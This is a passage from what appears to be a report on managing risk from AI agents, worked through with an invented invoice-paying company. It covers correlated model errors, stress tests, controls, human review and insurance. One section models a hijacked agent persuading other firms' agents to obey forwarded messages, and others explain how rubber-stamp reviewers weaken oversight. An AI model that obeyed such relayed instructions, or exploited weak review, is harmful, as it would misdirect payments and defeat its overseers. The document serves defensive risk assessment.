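Using models from different suppliers reduces shared failures only to the extent that the models fail on different cases, and they often fail on the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement is unsurprising because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

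*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from three suppliers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A group of agents may therefore make more similar mistakes than the people it replaces.

Correlation also limits what a large panel can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of *k* models is worth:

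effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The errors of nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The models had to judge how one sentence relates to another, and people often disagree about this, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

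These pairwise correlations can understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), about twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. A few mistakes in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong on those problems, so the exact figure is uncertain. Chen also gave models 79 science questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right as multiple choice, but all of them got the same ten wrong when they had to write their own answers, which is closer to what most agents do.

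Mixing models still helps. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. Coding agents from several vendors wrote 48 versions, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Yet a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all five.

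Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that makes it possible to estimate the benefit for the invoice agent. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the invented company pays an invoice only when two agents agree, and each agent would fail on 120 of the year's 120,000 invoices. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same invoice about once in eight years. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family, at which both agents would fail on the same invoice 43 times a year. At 0.26, their figure for models from different families, this would happen 31 times a year.

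They found a smaller benefit in their own data, where two models judged whether the same statements were true. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false statements, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another way of reading the models' internal states, the share was slightly higher across families. But their models made so many mistakes that much of the overlap was chance. When mistakes are rare, nearly all of the overlap comes from correlation, so reducing the correlation should help more. The correlation could be quite different for agents that handle invoices.

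Models' outputs may be a better guide to how much they differ than their suppliers' names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how well two models' answers to the same prompts compress together, which indicates how similarly the models write. On questions with fixed answers, groups of five models chosen to be dissimilar gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. There is less evidence from agents, but *ProbeAgent* (2026), which collected 1,244 explained agent failures, also found that related configurations share more ways of failing.

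None of these studies measured the effect of a faulty update. A second supplier should help more with faulty updates, because suppliers release updates separately. If the agents in the $10,000 example were split evenly between two suppliers' models, and the suppliers' faults were independent, the standard deviation would fall from $994 to $703. Faults would happen about twice as often, but each would cost the group half as much. A tool that both suppliers' agents rely on would undo part of this benefit, so Nagaraj and Lee want the register of agents to list shared tools, prompts and credentials as well as models.

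### How one failure can cause others

A fault can also start in one agent and spread. How far it spreads depends mostly on how many further failures each failure causes on average. Suppose a hijacked invoice agent emails the agents of 40 trading partners, and any agent that obeys the message sends it to 40 more. If each recipient has a 2% chance of obeying, each failure causes 0.8 others on average, and the whole chain averages 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 failures, including the first. At 3%, each failure causes 1.2 others on average. Many chains will still die out, but one that takes hold can reach about 31% of the network's agents.

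The threshold is at one further failure per failure. Nagaraj and Lee prove this for large networks with random links, where the share *S* that a large outbreak reaches satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

and β is the average number of further failures. Real networks have hubs, such as a supplier that sells to everyone, so the exact threshold will differ.

Agents can pass on failures through shared credentials and tools, or by persuading one another. Nagaraj and Lee's model adds the effects of the two routes. An assessor who checked only credentials might find a β of 0.8 and consider the network safe, although persuasion adds another 0.4, for a total of 1.2. Adding the two is correct if a persuaded agent then spreads the failure by both routes. If a persuaded agent can only persuade others, the larger of the two numbers determines whether a large outbreak is possible.

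Dividing the agents into isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group, but only if the groups have separate credentials and can't message each other. It doesn't help much against an attacker who can start an outbreak in every group.

### Agents that defer to one another

Nagaraj and Lee's most surprising result is that agents can fail together even if every one runs on a different model. Suppose that an invoice agent, when unsure about a supplier, checks what other firms' agents did and partly follows them. Let λ be the share of the other agents' average loss that this adds to an agent's own. The average loss is then

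average loss = loss from the agent's own mistakes / (1 − λ)

If an agent's own mistakes cost $100 a month and λ is 0.1, the average loss is $111. If a wave of fraud makes all the agents less confident and λ rises to 0.6, the average loss rises to $250 at every firm in the same month. Adding agents or suppliers would not average out this increase, because the agents all tend to copy one another when conditions are bad.

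The theorem assumes that deference rises under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models replaced financial professionals in a test of herding. The models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, though instructions to maximise profit made some of them copy more. The experiment did not vary stress. Until that is tested, a sensible precaution is to keep the same rules for relying on other agents during a backlog as on a quiet day.

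Nagaraj and Lee's simulations again use illustrative numbers. Their theorems hold for other numbers too, but only under the stated assumptions. The unit of loss in the first and last rows is arbitrary.

| What they prove | Main assumptions | Illustrative numbers |
|---|---|---|
| With a shared fault, the average loss in the worst years stays above the long-run average, however many agents there are | The fault hits all agents at once; their other losses are independent | 0.75 in the worst 5% of cases, against a long-run average of 0.18 |
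| Large outbreaks become possible when each failure causes more than one other | A large network with random links | With β at 2, an outbreak reaches 80% of agents, or 5% if it starts in one of 16 isolated groups |
| Deference can produce shared losses without a shared model | Deference rises under stress, for all agents together | 0.29 in the worst 5% of cases, against a long-run average of 0.17 |

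### A stress test for a faulty update

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the chance of a fault across a whole fleet is very hard to estimate, because an operator may have seen one such event or none. A stress test avoids this problem because the assessor assumes that a severe event has happened and traces the resulting losses.

Suppose that 200 firms, each the size of the invented company, use the same invoice agent. The scenario and all its figures are invented:

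1. On a Monday, the vendor updates the agent at all 200 firms. The new version accepts an email as confirmation of new bank details, although the firms' rules require a phone call.
2. Fraudsters discover this and send the same kind of forged notice to every firm. At each one, they redirect the payments of three large suppliers, which together receive 5% of what the firm pays out, or $36,000 a working day. Three changes are too few to set off the alarm for six edits in a day.
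3. Nobody notices for five working days, so each firm sends the fraudsters $180,000.
4. A bank might recover half of this for a single firm. With 200 firms asking for help in the same week, the assessor assumes that banks recover only a tenth. Each firm loses $162,000, and the group loses $32.4 million.

The fourth step is easy to forget. A stress test, like the loss estimates for attacks, should not assume that safeguards will work as well as they do on an ordinary day.

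The assessor can then change one part of the scenario at a time:

| Change | Loss across the group |
|---|---|
| None | $32.4 million |
| Half the firms use another supplier's agent, which has no fault | $16.2 million |
| The firms notice after one day | $6.5 million |
| The vendor updates ten firms first and waits a week, and banks can recover half | $0.9 million |
| Payment software blocks new accounts until a clerk records a phone call | None |

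The staged update looks excellent only because the fraudsters attack in the first week. If they discovered the fault a month later, all 200 firms would already have it. Staging also delays any security fixes in the update for the other 190 firms.

For irreversible actions, Nagaraj and Lee prove that the only remedy besides removing the agents' ability to perform them is to expose fewer agents to the shared fault. The table is mostly consistent with this result. However, their model treats the harm as a single event, while this fraud continues for days, so noticing the fault sooner also helps, although it cannot recover the first day's payments.

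### Working back from an unacceptable loss

A stress test can miss any disaster that its designer did not imagine. A reverse stress test starts from an unacceptable loss and works back to what could cause it. Suppose the vendor could not survive claims of $100 million, the kind of simultaneous claim that insurers also fear. The 200 firms pay out $144 million a day between them, and if banks recover a tenth,

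loss = $144 million × share of payments redirected × working days unnoticed × 0.9

The loss reaches $100 million when the share multiplied by the number of days is about 0.77. The assessor then looks for ways to reach that number:

- Fraudsters redirect 5% of payments for about 15 working days. This is plausible at firms that rely on suppliers to complain about missing payments.
- They redirect 25% of payments for three days. This would mean changing many suppliers' details, so the alarm for six edits in a day would probably sound unless they spread the changes out.
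- They redirect everything for most of one day. The agent can do this through its unused permission to import bank details in bulk, and the alarm might not sound if it counts an import as one edit.

The last of these did not appear in the original scenario, and each firm can rule it out by removing the permission. The assessor should also look for causes other than an update. A fault in the software that connects the agents to the banks could redirect payments at firms that use different models.

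Nagaraj and Lee recommend adding up the expected losses from individual agents and checking the total against a separate estimate based on fleet-wide indicators, such as the share of agents that run on one model. A large gap between the two suggests that the assessor has missed a way for losses to spread. But the second estimate requires a history of incidents across many fleets, which few assessors will have.

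### What diversity costs

For a single firm, a second supplier may cost more than it saves. Suppose the invented company moves half its invoices to another supplier's agent, which fails twice as often. The company's incidents would rise from 24 a year to 36, and its expected annual loss from $148,000 to $222,000. A faulty update like the one in the stress test would cost it $81,000 instead of $162,000, but that saving does not justify an extra $74,000 a year, because the company would be exposed to faulty updates from two suppliers.

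The company would also have to maintain a separate harness, set of credentials and log format for the second agent. It would need about 15,000 clean test runs per agent to make the same claim about both that it made about one, and each agent's live record would grow half as fast. Fraudsters could also target whichever agent is easier to fool.

Weaker models can also make a majority vote less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Chen found that, on a hard set of questions, votes among three models of unequal quality were about 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three. When the models were about equally accurate, a mixed group beat repeated runs of the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

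The case for diversity is stronger for the 200 firms as a group. If they did not all choose the same supplier, the group's loss in the scenario would halve, and no firm would have to maintain a second system. But every firm has a good reason to choose the most reliable agent, so they may well end up with the same one. Reid and colleagues point out that failures in open environments can appear across the whole population of agents, beyond the reach of any single firm's controls. A bank or regulator that deals with many of the firms is better placed to notice that they rely on the same agent.

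A single firm can often get more from a different kind of check than from a second model. Ron and colleagues traced most of the shared errors in their experiment to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification given to every coding agent. If the invoice company's instructions don't explain how to handle a credit note, two suppliers' agents may well make the same wrong guess. Clearer instructions would help both agents, and a clerk can phone a supplier to check without relying on either model.

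## Deciding how much autonomy to allow

The invented company now has estimates of how often its agent fails and what the failures cost. It has to use these estimates to decide, for each thing the agent can do, whether to allow it, allow it up to a limit, have someone check it first, or take the ability away.

Xu and colleagues give a simple rule for the choice. A control is worth having when

expected loss without the control − expected loss with it ≥ extra cost of the control

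Checking an agent's actions takes staff time and delays legitimate work. The company has to decide whether to check an action using what it knows before the agent acts, since a log that looks alarming only after a payment has gone out can't stop the payment. Blanket rules, such as checking every payment, are best only when the type of action is enough to show that a check is worth the time and delay.

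### Checking every invoice, or only some

The 24 incidents a year that get past the afternoon clerk have an expected cost of $148,000, or $1.23 per invoice. Suppose a second employee could prevent 80% of these losses by spending six minutes checking each payment against the original invoice and the supplier's contract, at a cost of $4 per check. Checking every invoice would cost more than it saved, because even a perfect check would save only $1.23 per invoice on average. With sigma at 2, the more pessimistic estimate, a perfect check would save $2.96 per invoice, still less than $4.

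But some invoices carry more risk than others. The agent changes suppliers' bank details 300 times a year. The employee could check each of these requests and the seven or so invoices that the supplier sends over the next two months. That makes 2,400 invoices, or 2% of the total. If they account for half of the expected loss, checking them costs $9,600 and saves about $59,000. The checks pay for themselves if they prevent at least 13% of these losses, so the company doesn't need to know exactly how effective they are.

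| Control (invented figures) | Cost a year | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Second check on every invoice | $480,000 | $118,000 |
| Second check on the riskiest 2% | $9,600 | $59,000 |
| Cap of $50,000 on any one loss | $25,000 | $19,000 |

The company could enforce the cap by having a clerk release larger payments and by holding payments to a recently changed account once they total $50,000. Few incidents cost more than $50,000, so this cuts the expected loss by only 13%. The cap therefore fails the simple rule.

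However, the cap also cuts the standard deviation of annual losses from about $93,000 to $52,000, and the average loss in the worst 1% of years from $630,000 to roughly $300,000. If the company keeps a reserve to cover such a year, and tying up money costs it 5% a year, the smaller reserve saves about $16,500 a year, enough that the cap saves more than it costs. If sigma is really 2, the cap is worth far more, because it would cut the expected loss by 47% and the standard deviation from about $535,000 to $75,000.

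Xu and colleagues add a charge for the worst cases to the expected loss. In their scheme, a deployment is viable only if the value of the work exceeds the sum of the expected loss, this charge, and the costs of control and administration. If no available control achieves that, the company should refuse the deployment.

Suppose the agent saves $250,000 a year in wages. With the second check on 2% of invoices, the check and the remaining losses together cost about $98,000, which leaves about $152,000 before any charge for bad years. If the company checked every invoice, the checks would cost more than the wages saved, and paying the invoices by hand would be cheaper. A fair comparison also adds to the agent's savings the losses that clerks' mistakes would have caused.

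### Harms without a price

The cost rule works only for harms that the company can express in dollars. The fines and legal fees that would follow a leak of suppliers' bank details may be much smaller than the harm to the suppliers. In the earlier example of an agent that pays suppliers with foreign-sounding names three days late, each supplier might lose only a few dollars in interest, and a company that used this figure would conclude that the unfair treatment hardly matters. Injuries and breaches of the law are also hard to express in dollars.

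A company also has little financial reason to count losses it passes on to others. Nagaraj and Lee prove in their model that connected firms therefore spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall is larger when a firm's failure can spread further.

They propose a separate limit for each kind of harm, plus a hard limit on irreversible disasters:

expected shortfall of harm k ≤ Bₖ, for every kind of harm k

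P(irreversible catastrophe) ≤ ε

Bₖ is the most that the company will accept of harm *k*, and ε is the highest chance of a catastrophe that it will accept. A low financial loss can't make up for a large leak, because the agent has to satisfy every limit. The invented company might choose these:

| Harm | Limit | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | An average of $500,000 in the worst 1% of years | Finance director |
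| Exposed bank details | An average of 400 suppliers in the worst 1% of years | Head of security |
| Unfair treatment | A gap of half a day in average payment times between groups of suppliers | Head of compliance |
| Redirection of all suppliers' payments at once | The agent must be unable to do it | Board |

The financial limit makes the cap necessary, since the average loss in the worst years is $630,000 without the cap. The limit on unfair treatment departs from Nagaraj and Lee's scheme, which measures harm one episode at a time, because the unfairness appears only across many payments.

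One objection is that every limit implies a price. Suppose each $10,000 a year spent on data controls halves the number of suppliers exposed in a bad year. Reducing the number from 3,000 to 375 takes three halvings, or $30,000 a year. Another $10,000 would protect about 190 more suppliers, at about $53 each. A board that stops at 375 has decided that the extra protection isn't worth $53 per supplier.

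Nagaraj and Lee accept this and calculate such prices themselves. They object to a fixed exchange rate because it hides a value judgement inside a constant. With separate limits, the people responsible for each harm have to make that judgement openly, and only a senior committee or the board can trade one harm against another. This is a good reason to use limits, provided the board sees the $53 figure before it sets a limit.

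### Why containment is not like bank capital

A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses that the bank did not expect. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a company cannot treat containment (its permissions, caps, reviews, backups and shutdown controls) as the equivalent for agents and ask how much it needs in total, because capital depends on three properties that agents' harms and controls lack.

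A bank can hold one reserve against all its losses because they are all measured in money. An agent might lose money, leak data and break a rule in the same episode, and these harms have no common unit, so no single reserve can cover all three.

A dollar of capital also offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises, whereas a control works only against certain losses. Excellent backups, for example, can't stop a fraudulent payment at a company with too few reviewers. The benefit of each extra unit of a control also varies. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the first units of review capacity each reduced the 99% value at risk by about $4,056, but the last ones each reduced it by only $589.

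Finally, capital can make good a loss after it happens, but no reserve can make leaked data secret again. This is the strongest part of the argument, but Nagaraj and Lee apply it too widely. They count an irrevocable payment as a harm that no reserve can undo. The company can't get the $90,000 back from a fraudster, but it can replace the money from its savings, which leaves it in much the same position as before. When an irreversible action causes a loss that can be replaced like this, a reserve or insurance is a reasonable alternative to more control, as long as the company can afford the largest such loss.

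### Whether only prevention can meet a hard limit

A limit on the chance of a catastrophe per episode can look strict and still allow many catastrophes. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, review left a chance of about 0.066% per episode. At that rate, a system with a million sessions a year would cause about 660 irreversible catastrophes a year. To expect no more than one in 100 years, the invoice company would need a rate of one in 12 million invoices or lower. That is far too low to confirm by testing, so the company has to make the action impossible.

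Nagaraj and Lee also have a formula that can show, before anyone builds the agent, whether prevention is necessary. If irreversible harm costs at least θ each time and happens with probability *p*, then

average loss in the worst 1% of cases ≥ θ × min(1, p / 0.01)

In the example, θ is $50,000 and *p* is about 0.59%, so the minimum is about $29,700, compared with a limit of $2,500. Under the example's assumptions, only prevention can lower that minimum.

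By the same calculation, the invoice agent's unused permission to import bank details in bulk had an expected shortfall of about $2.2 million, more than four times the company's financial limit.

This calculation wrongly treats the loss as fixed. When harm accumulates, as in a fraud that continues until somebody notices, faster detection reduces the loss. If the company noticed within one working day instead of five, the loss would be $720,000 and the minimum would fall to $432,000, which is below the limit. The company should still remove the permission, because the agent never uses it.

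The result depends most on the assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action, which Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation contradicts. The simulated reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, including irreversible transfers. If review blocks a share of these actions, the minimum shrinks by that share. In their example, irreversible transfers put the expected shortfall at nearly 60 times the limit, so review would have to stop about 98% of them to meet the limit, which is very demanding but not impossible.

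The distinction between review and prevention is also less clear than the theorem implies. Nagaraj and Lee count it as prevention if an irreversible action has to go through a separate process with its own authorisation, outside the agent's control. A second signature that the agent can't bypass would qualify. But if the person signing approves everything, the agent can still cause the harm. The defensible version of their claim is that an agent should never be able to complete a catastrophic action alone, and that a human signature counts as prevention only to the extent that the signer checks the action.

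Removing a permission has another advantage over review, which Nagaraj and Lee show in a model of attackers who keep improving. An agent can't misuse an ability it doesn't have, however skilled the attacker becomes, but a company that relies on detection has to keep upgrading it to maintain the same protection.

### Reviewers who nearly always approve

People find it hard to keep looking for mistakes they rarely see. If half of the company's 24 incidents are among the 2,400 riskiest invoices, the second employee finds nothing wrong with 199 out of every 200 of them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls this problem automation bias and lists it among the risks of agents. Fintech News Singapore describes it as over-trusting systems that have been reliable in the past.

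A better agent can therefore lead to more losses. Suppose a new model halves the agent's failures, from 120 a year to 60. The afternoon clerk, who now seldom finds anything wrong, catches only 40% of failures instead of 80%. The number of incidents then rises from 24 a year to 36.

The company won't detect the decline by applying the cost rule. If the second check on the riskiest invoices prevented only 20% of losses instead of 80%, it would still save about $15,000 and cost $9,600. The company has to measure the check directly by planting errors, as it does with the clerk. It can also make approval take some work. Before approving a change of bank details, the employee might have to enter the phone number from the supplier's contract and the name of the person who confirmed the change. An employee could invent these, but that is more serious than clicking a button without reading.

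Planted errors also help the employee stay attentive, because they make mistakes less rare. If the company adds 100 a year to the 2,400 invoices, the employee should find something wrong about once in 22 checks instead of once in 200.

### Widening permissions in stages

By the end of the trial before release, the agent was paying invoices of up to $500. To raise the limit, the company collects separate evidence for each size of payment. The agent prepares the larger payments, staff release them, and the company counts the mistakes that would have caused a loss.

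To decide how many invoices are enough, the company can combine the 3/n rule with the loss it is willing to risk. If *N* invoices a year fall in the new size range, each could lose at most *L*, and the company accepts an expected loss of *T* a year, then it needs

n ≥ 3 × N × L / T

clean invoices. This is cautious because it assumes that every incident costs the maximum.

Suppose the company accepts losses of $125,000 a year for each range. It receives 50,000 invoices a year between $500 and $5,000, so it needs 6,000 without an incident, which takes about six weeks. Even an agent that causes one incident in 5,000 invoices would pass only about 30% of the time, so the company might decide in advance to run a longer trial and allow an incident or two.

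It receives only 4,000 invoices a year between $5,000 and $50,000, and would need 4,800 clean ones, or more than a year's worth. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the agent will never earn this permission under a strict reading of the rule. The company can keep checking these invoices instead, at a cost of $16,000 a year. Its decisions might then look like this:

| What the agent wants to do | Decision |
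|---|---|
| Read invoices and post entries in the accounts | Allow, but block channels for sending data out |
| Pay up to $5,000 to an established account | Allow |
| Pay $5,000 to $50,000 to an established account | Allow after a second check |
| Pay more than $50,000 | A clerk releases the payment |
| Change bank details, or pay an account changed in the past two months | Allow after a second check; the software also requires a record of a phone call |
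| Import bank details in bulk, or delete supplier records | Remove the permission |

The company should decide in advance what will make it withdraw a permission, because after an incident the people who depend on the agent will have reasons to make an exception. It might choose these triggers:

- If the agent tries to use a permission it doesn't have, the software suspends it until someone has read the log.
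- If the clerk catches fewer than 60% of planted errors, the agent's payment limit drops to $500 until the rate recovers.
- If the vendor changes the model, staff release every payment until the company has compared the old and new versions on stored invoices.
- If one incident costs more than $50,000, the cap has failed, and all payments stop until the company knows why.
- If another firm reports a new kind of attack, the company repeats its loss estimate. Nagaraj and Lee recommend this because the old estimate covers only the attacks that people knew about.

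A company can withdraw an agent only if someone else can do the work. Processing 480 invoices a day at six minutes each takes 48 hours of staff time, or six full-time employees. A company that has let all of its payment staff go will be under great pressure to leave a faulty agent running.

### Who should challenge the assessment

The team that built the agent usually wants to give it more autonomy, so someone else should test the case for doing so. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people who can change the outcome. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for challengers with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made. Under the guidance, the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation.

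Few people at the invented company have all three qualities. The vendor's engineers know the agent best but profit from its wider use. The internal auditor is independent and has the directors' attention but may not know how to attack an agent. The company could hire outside testers and give the auditor power to block the next stage. Nagaraj and Lee recommend a similar division of duties for larger organisations, in which one team runs the agent, another sets its limits and tests it, and auditors check both teams.

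They also suggest what challengers should try. In their simulation, moderately increasing several aspects of an attack at once, such as its frequency and reach, exceeded every limit by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3. Attackers are likely to prefer such combinations to a single spectacular technique because they take fewer resources. Testers at the invoice company might send a forged change of bank details on the busiest afternoon of the month, from a supplier whose phone line they know to be closed.

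Challengers should also check the cost calculations. The claim that 2% of invoices account for half of the expected loss is a guess, so a good challenger would ask what happens if it is wrong. Even if they account for only a tenth, the second check saves about $11,800 and costs $9,600, so the decision to use it still holds, though barely.

### What official guidance asks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, which became the main American guidance on banks' use of models, in 2011. As Nagaraj and Lee summarise SR 11-7, banks can't eliminate the risk of relying on faulty or misused models, so they have to identify, measure, monitor and control it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026.

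The new guidance keeps the principle that more important models need closer scrutiny, but it leaves out generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks therefore have to rely on their general risk management to choose controls for agents. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which would be a poor fit for agents because they take actions. The guidance is not enforceable, and the supervisors expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. When it came out, the OCC announced that the supervisors planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

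The OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess the AI that banks use. It suggests that banks classify uses by the consequences of failure, the amount of agency transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight, more than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with drafting. Banks don't need a separate statement of how much AI risk they accept, because the OCC wants them to manage that risk within existing categories such as operational and compliance risk. They could still set separate limits for each kind of harm.

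Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what a bank may document before deploying an agent and after any material change: what the agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, what it can do, and when a person has to review or suspend it. The OCC framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. For the invoice agent, monitoring is enough only while a payment is still in the queue. The framework mostly lists what banks "may" or "could" do, and Morrison Foerster notes that it creates no enforceable requirements.

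NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

Singapore launched a framework specifically for agents in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), organisations following it should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. IMDA, which wrote the framework, wants organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether human oversight still works. The invoice company's planted errors are one way to do this audit, and would give the company a number to show an examiner or an insurer.

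## Covering the remaining losses: escrow, collateral and insurance

With a second check on its riskiest invoices, the invented company still expects to lose about $89,000 a year through its agent, and much more in a bad year. It can pay for these losses itself or find someone else who will.

The agent's vendor will probably not pay much. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other model developers offer similar terms. If the invented company pays its vendor $60,000 a year on these terms, a $300,000 fraud leaves it at least $240,000 short. Several developers accept more responsibility when a model's output infringes copyright, but that doesn't help with misdirected payments.

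### Escrow, collateral, underwriting and premiums

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment and releases it to the seller only when agreed conditions are met. Online marketplaces use it to protect buyers from sellers who never deliver. Collateral is something of value that the seller pledges and will lose by failing to perform.

An underwriter examines a risk, decides whether to accept it and on what terms, and promises to pay for covered losses. The price of this promise is the premium. If the underwriter expects to pay out $1,000 on average, the actuarially fair premium is $1,000. The underwriter adds a loading for its costs, capital and profit, so with a 30% loading the customer pays $1,300.

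Escrow protects only the fee, so it isn't enough for the invoice agent, which has to spend the company's money before anyone can check the result.

### A $10 currency exchange

The Agentic Risk Standard of Hua and colleagues combines all of these. In their example, a user called Andy has an assistant agent, which hires another company's agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

1. The assistant offers a fee of $0.50, the provider asks for $2.00, and they settle on $2.00. Both sign an agreement that fixes the task, the deadline and the test of success. Every later step refers to a digital fingerprint of this agreement, so neither side can quietly change the terms.
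2. The assistant puts the $2.00 fee in escrow.
3. The provider asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and requires $1 of collateral. Andy pays the premium.
4. The provider locks up the $1. If it refuses, the exchange can go ahead only if Andy agrees to bear the whole risk himself.
5. The assistant approves the release of the $10. Either Andy or the underwriter also has to approve it.
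6. The provider exchanges the money through a bank and submits the receipt as evidence.
7. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the exchange succeeded, the provider gets its fee and its collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back.
8. After a covered failure, Andy can also claim for his loss, up to the policy's limit, and the provider can lose its collateral.

If the $10 is lost and the policy covers it, Andy loses only the $0.20 premium. The underwriter takes the provider's $1 and pays the other $9 itself, so it breaks even if about 2.2% of such exchanges fail.

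The collateral is too small to deter theft. A provider that kept the $10 would lose its $1 collateral and a $2 fee, and still be $7 better off. The underwriter therefore needs to know who the provider is, and it helps if the provider has a reputation to lose.

The evaluator has the hardest job, because the standard specifies who gets paid once the evaluator has decided whether the task succeeded, but leaves the agreement to define success. Andy's request includes an amount, two currencies, an account and a deadline, but no exchange rate, so a provider could give him a terrible rate and still produce a valid receipt.

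Three of the seven authors work at firms that would probably gain if the standard spread. Two are at t54.ai, which hosts the standard's code, and one is at Virtuals ACP, whose own system for trade between agents uses similar escrow. Anyone can check the settlement rules, so these ties matter more for the paper's claims about benefits, which rest on a simulation.

### How the simulated underwriter sets its terms

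The standard doesn't prescribe a way to price risk, so Hua and colleagues use a simple one for their simulation. The underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure is

p̂ = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp

where *p* is the true chance, *fn* is how often the underwriter mistakes a bad transaction for a good one, and *fp* is how often it makes the opposite mistake. For a transaction of amount *M*, it then sets

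collateral = M / (1 + e^(−s(p̂ − m)))

premium = p̂ × (M − collateral) × (1 + loading)

The midpoint *m* is the estimated chance of failure at which the provider has to pledge half the amount. The steepness *s* controls how sharply the collateral rises around that point.

Take a $100 transaction with an estimated 15% chance of failure, a midpoint of 0.20 and a steepness of 10. The collateral is $100 / (1 + e^0.5), or about $38. The underwriter could lose the other $62, so the fair premium is 15% of that, or $9.34. The same settings give these terms for other estimates:

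| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $18 | $4.09 |
| 15% | $38 | $9.34 |
| 20% | $50 | $10.00 |
| 30% | $73 | $8.07 |
| 50% | $95 | $2.37 |

An agent that fails in half its transactions gets a lower premium than one that fails in 1 of 20, because the less reliable agent's provider has to pledge nearly the whole amount as collateral. A buyer who compared only the premiums would choose the least reliable agent in the table.

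### The simulated market

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 transactions with a median value of about $55 and an average failure rate of 15%. Users bought cover when their own rough estimate of the expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers were 90% likely to post very small collateral but only 10% likely to post the full amount. When a provider refused, the user went ahead without cover half the time.

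With accurate risk estimates and no loading, users chose cover for 45% of transactions, and their average loss was 61% lower than in a market without underwriting. As the loading rose to 100%, the share of transactions covered fell to 13%, and the reduction in average loss shrank to 24%.

These reductions overstate the benefit to users because the simulation leaves out the premiums they paid. On the $100 transaction, the expected loss without cover is $15. The simulation counts the covered user's loss as zero, but the user has paid a $9.34 premium, so the real saving is $5.66. The saving comes from the provider's forfeited collateral, and a provider would probably raise its fee to recover that money.

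With no loading, the underwriter finished $1,412 in deficit, and Hua and colleagues conclude that it needs a positive loading to survive. An underwriter does need one to pay staff and hold capital, but the deficit is very weak evidence for this. A fair premium equals the expected payout by definition, so the underwriter breaks even on average. By a rough calculation from the simulation's inputs, chance alone would typically move the balance by $1,500 to $2,000 over that many transactions.

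Failures also became 12–23% less common, because some transactions never took place when providers refused to post collateral. Providers did not become more careful, since the simulation fixes each one's failure rate. Hua and colleagues say they did not try to match real-world rates, so these percentages are not forecasts.

In the simulation, an underwriter that misses every bad transaction and raises no false alarms estimates the risk at zero and charges no premiums. Adoption then rises to 82%, and the underwriter ends up $67,483 in debt. Users appear very well protected only because the simulation keeps paying claims after the underwriter's money has run out. A real underwriter would fail and leave claims unpaid, so low premiums and high adoption don't by themselves show that cover is reliable.

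### The insurance market in late 2026

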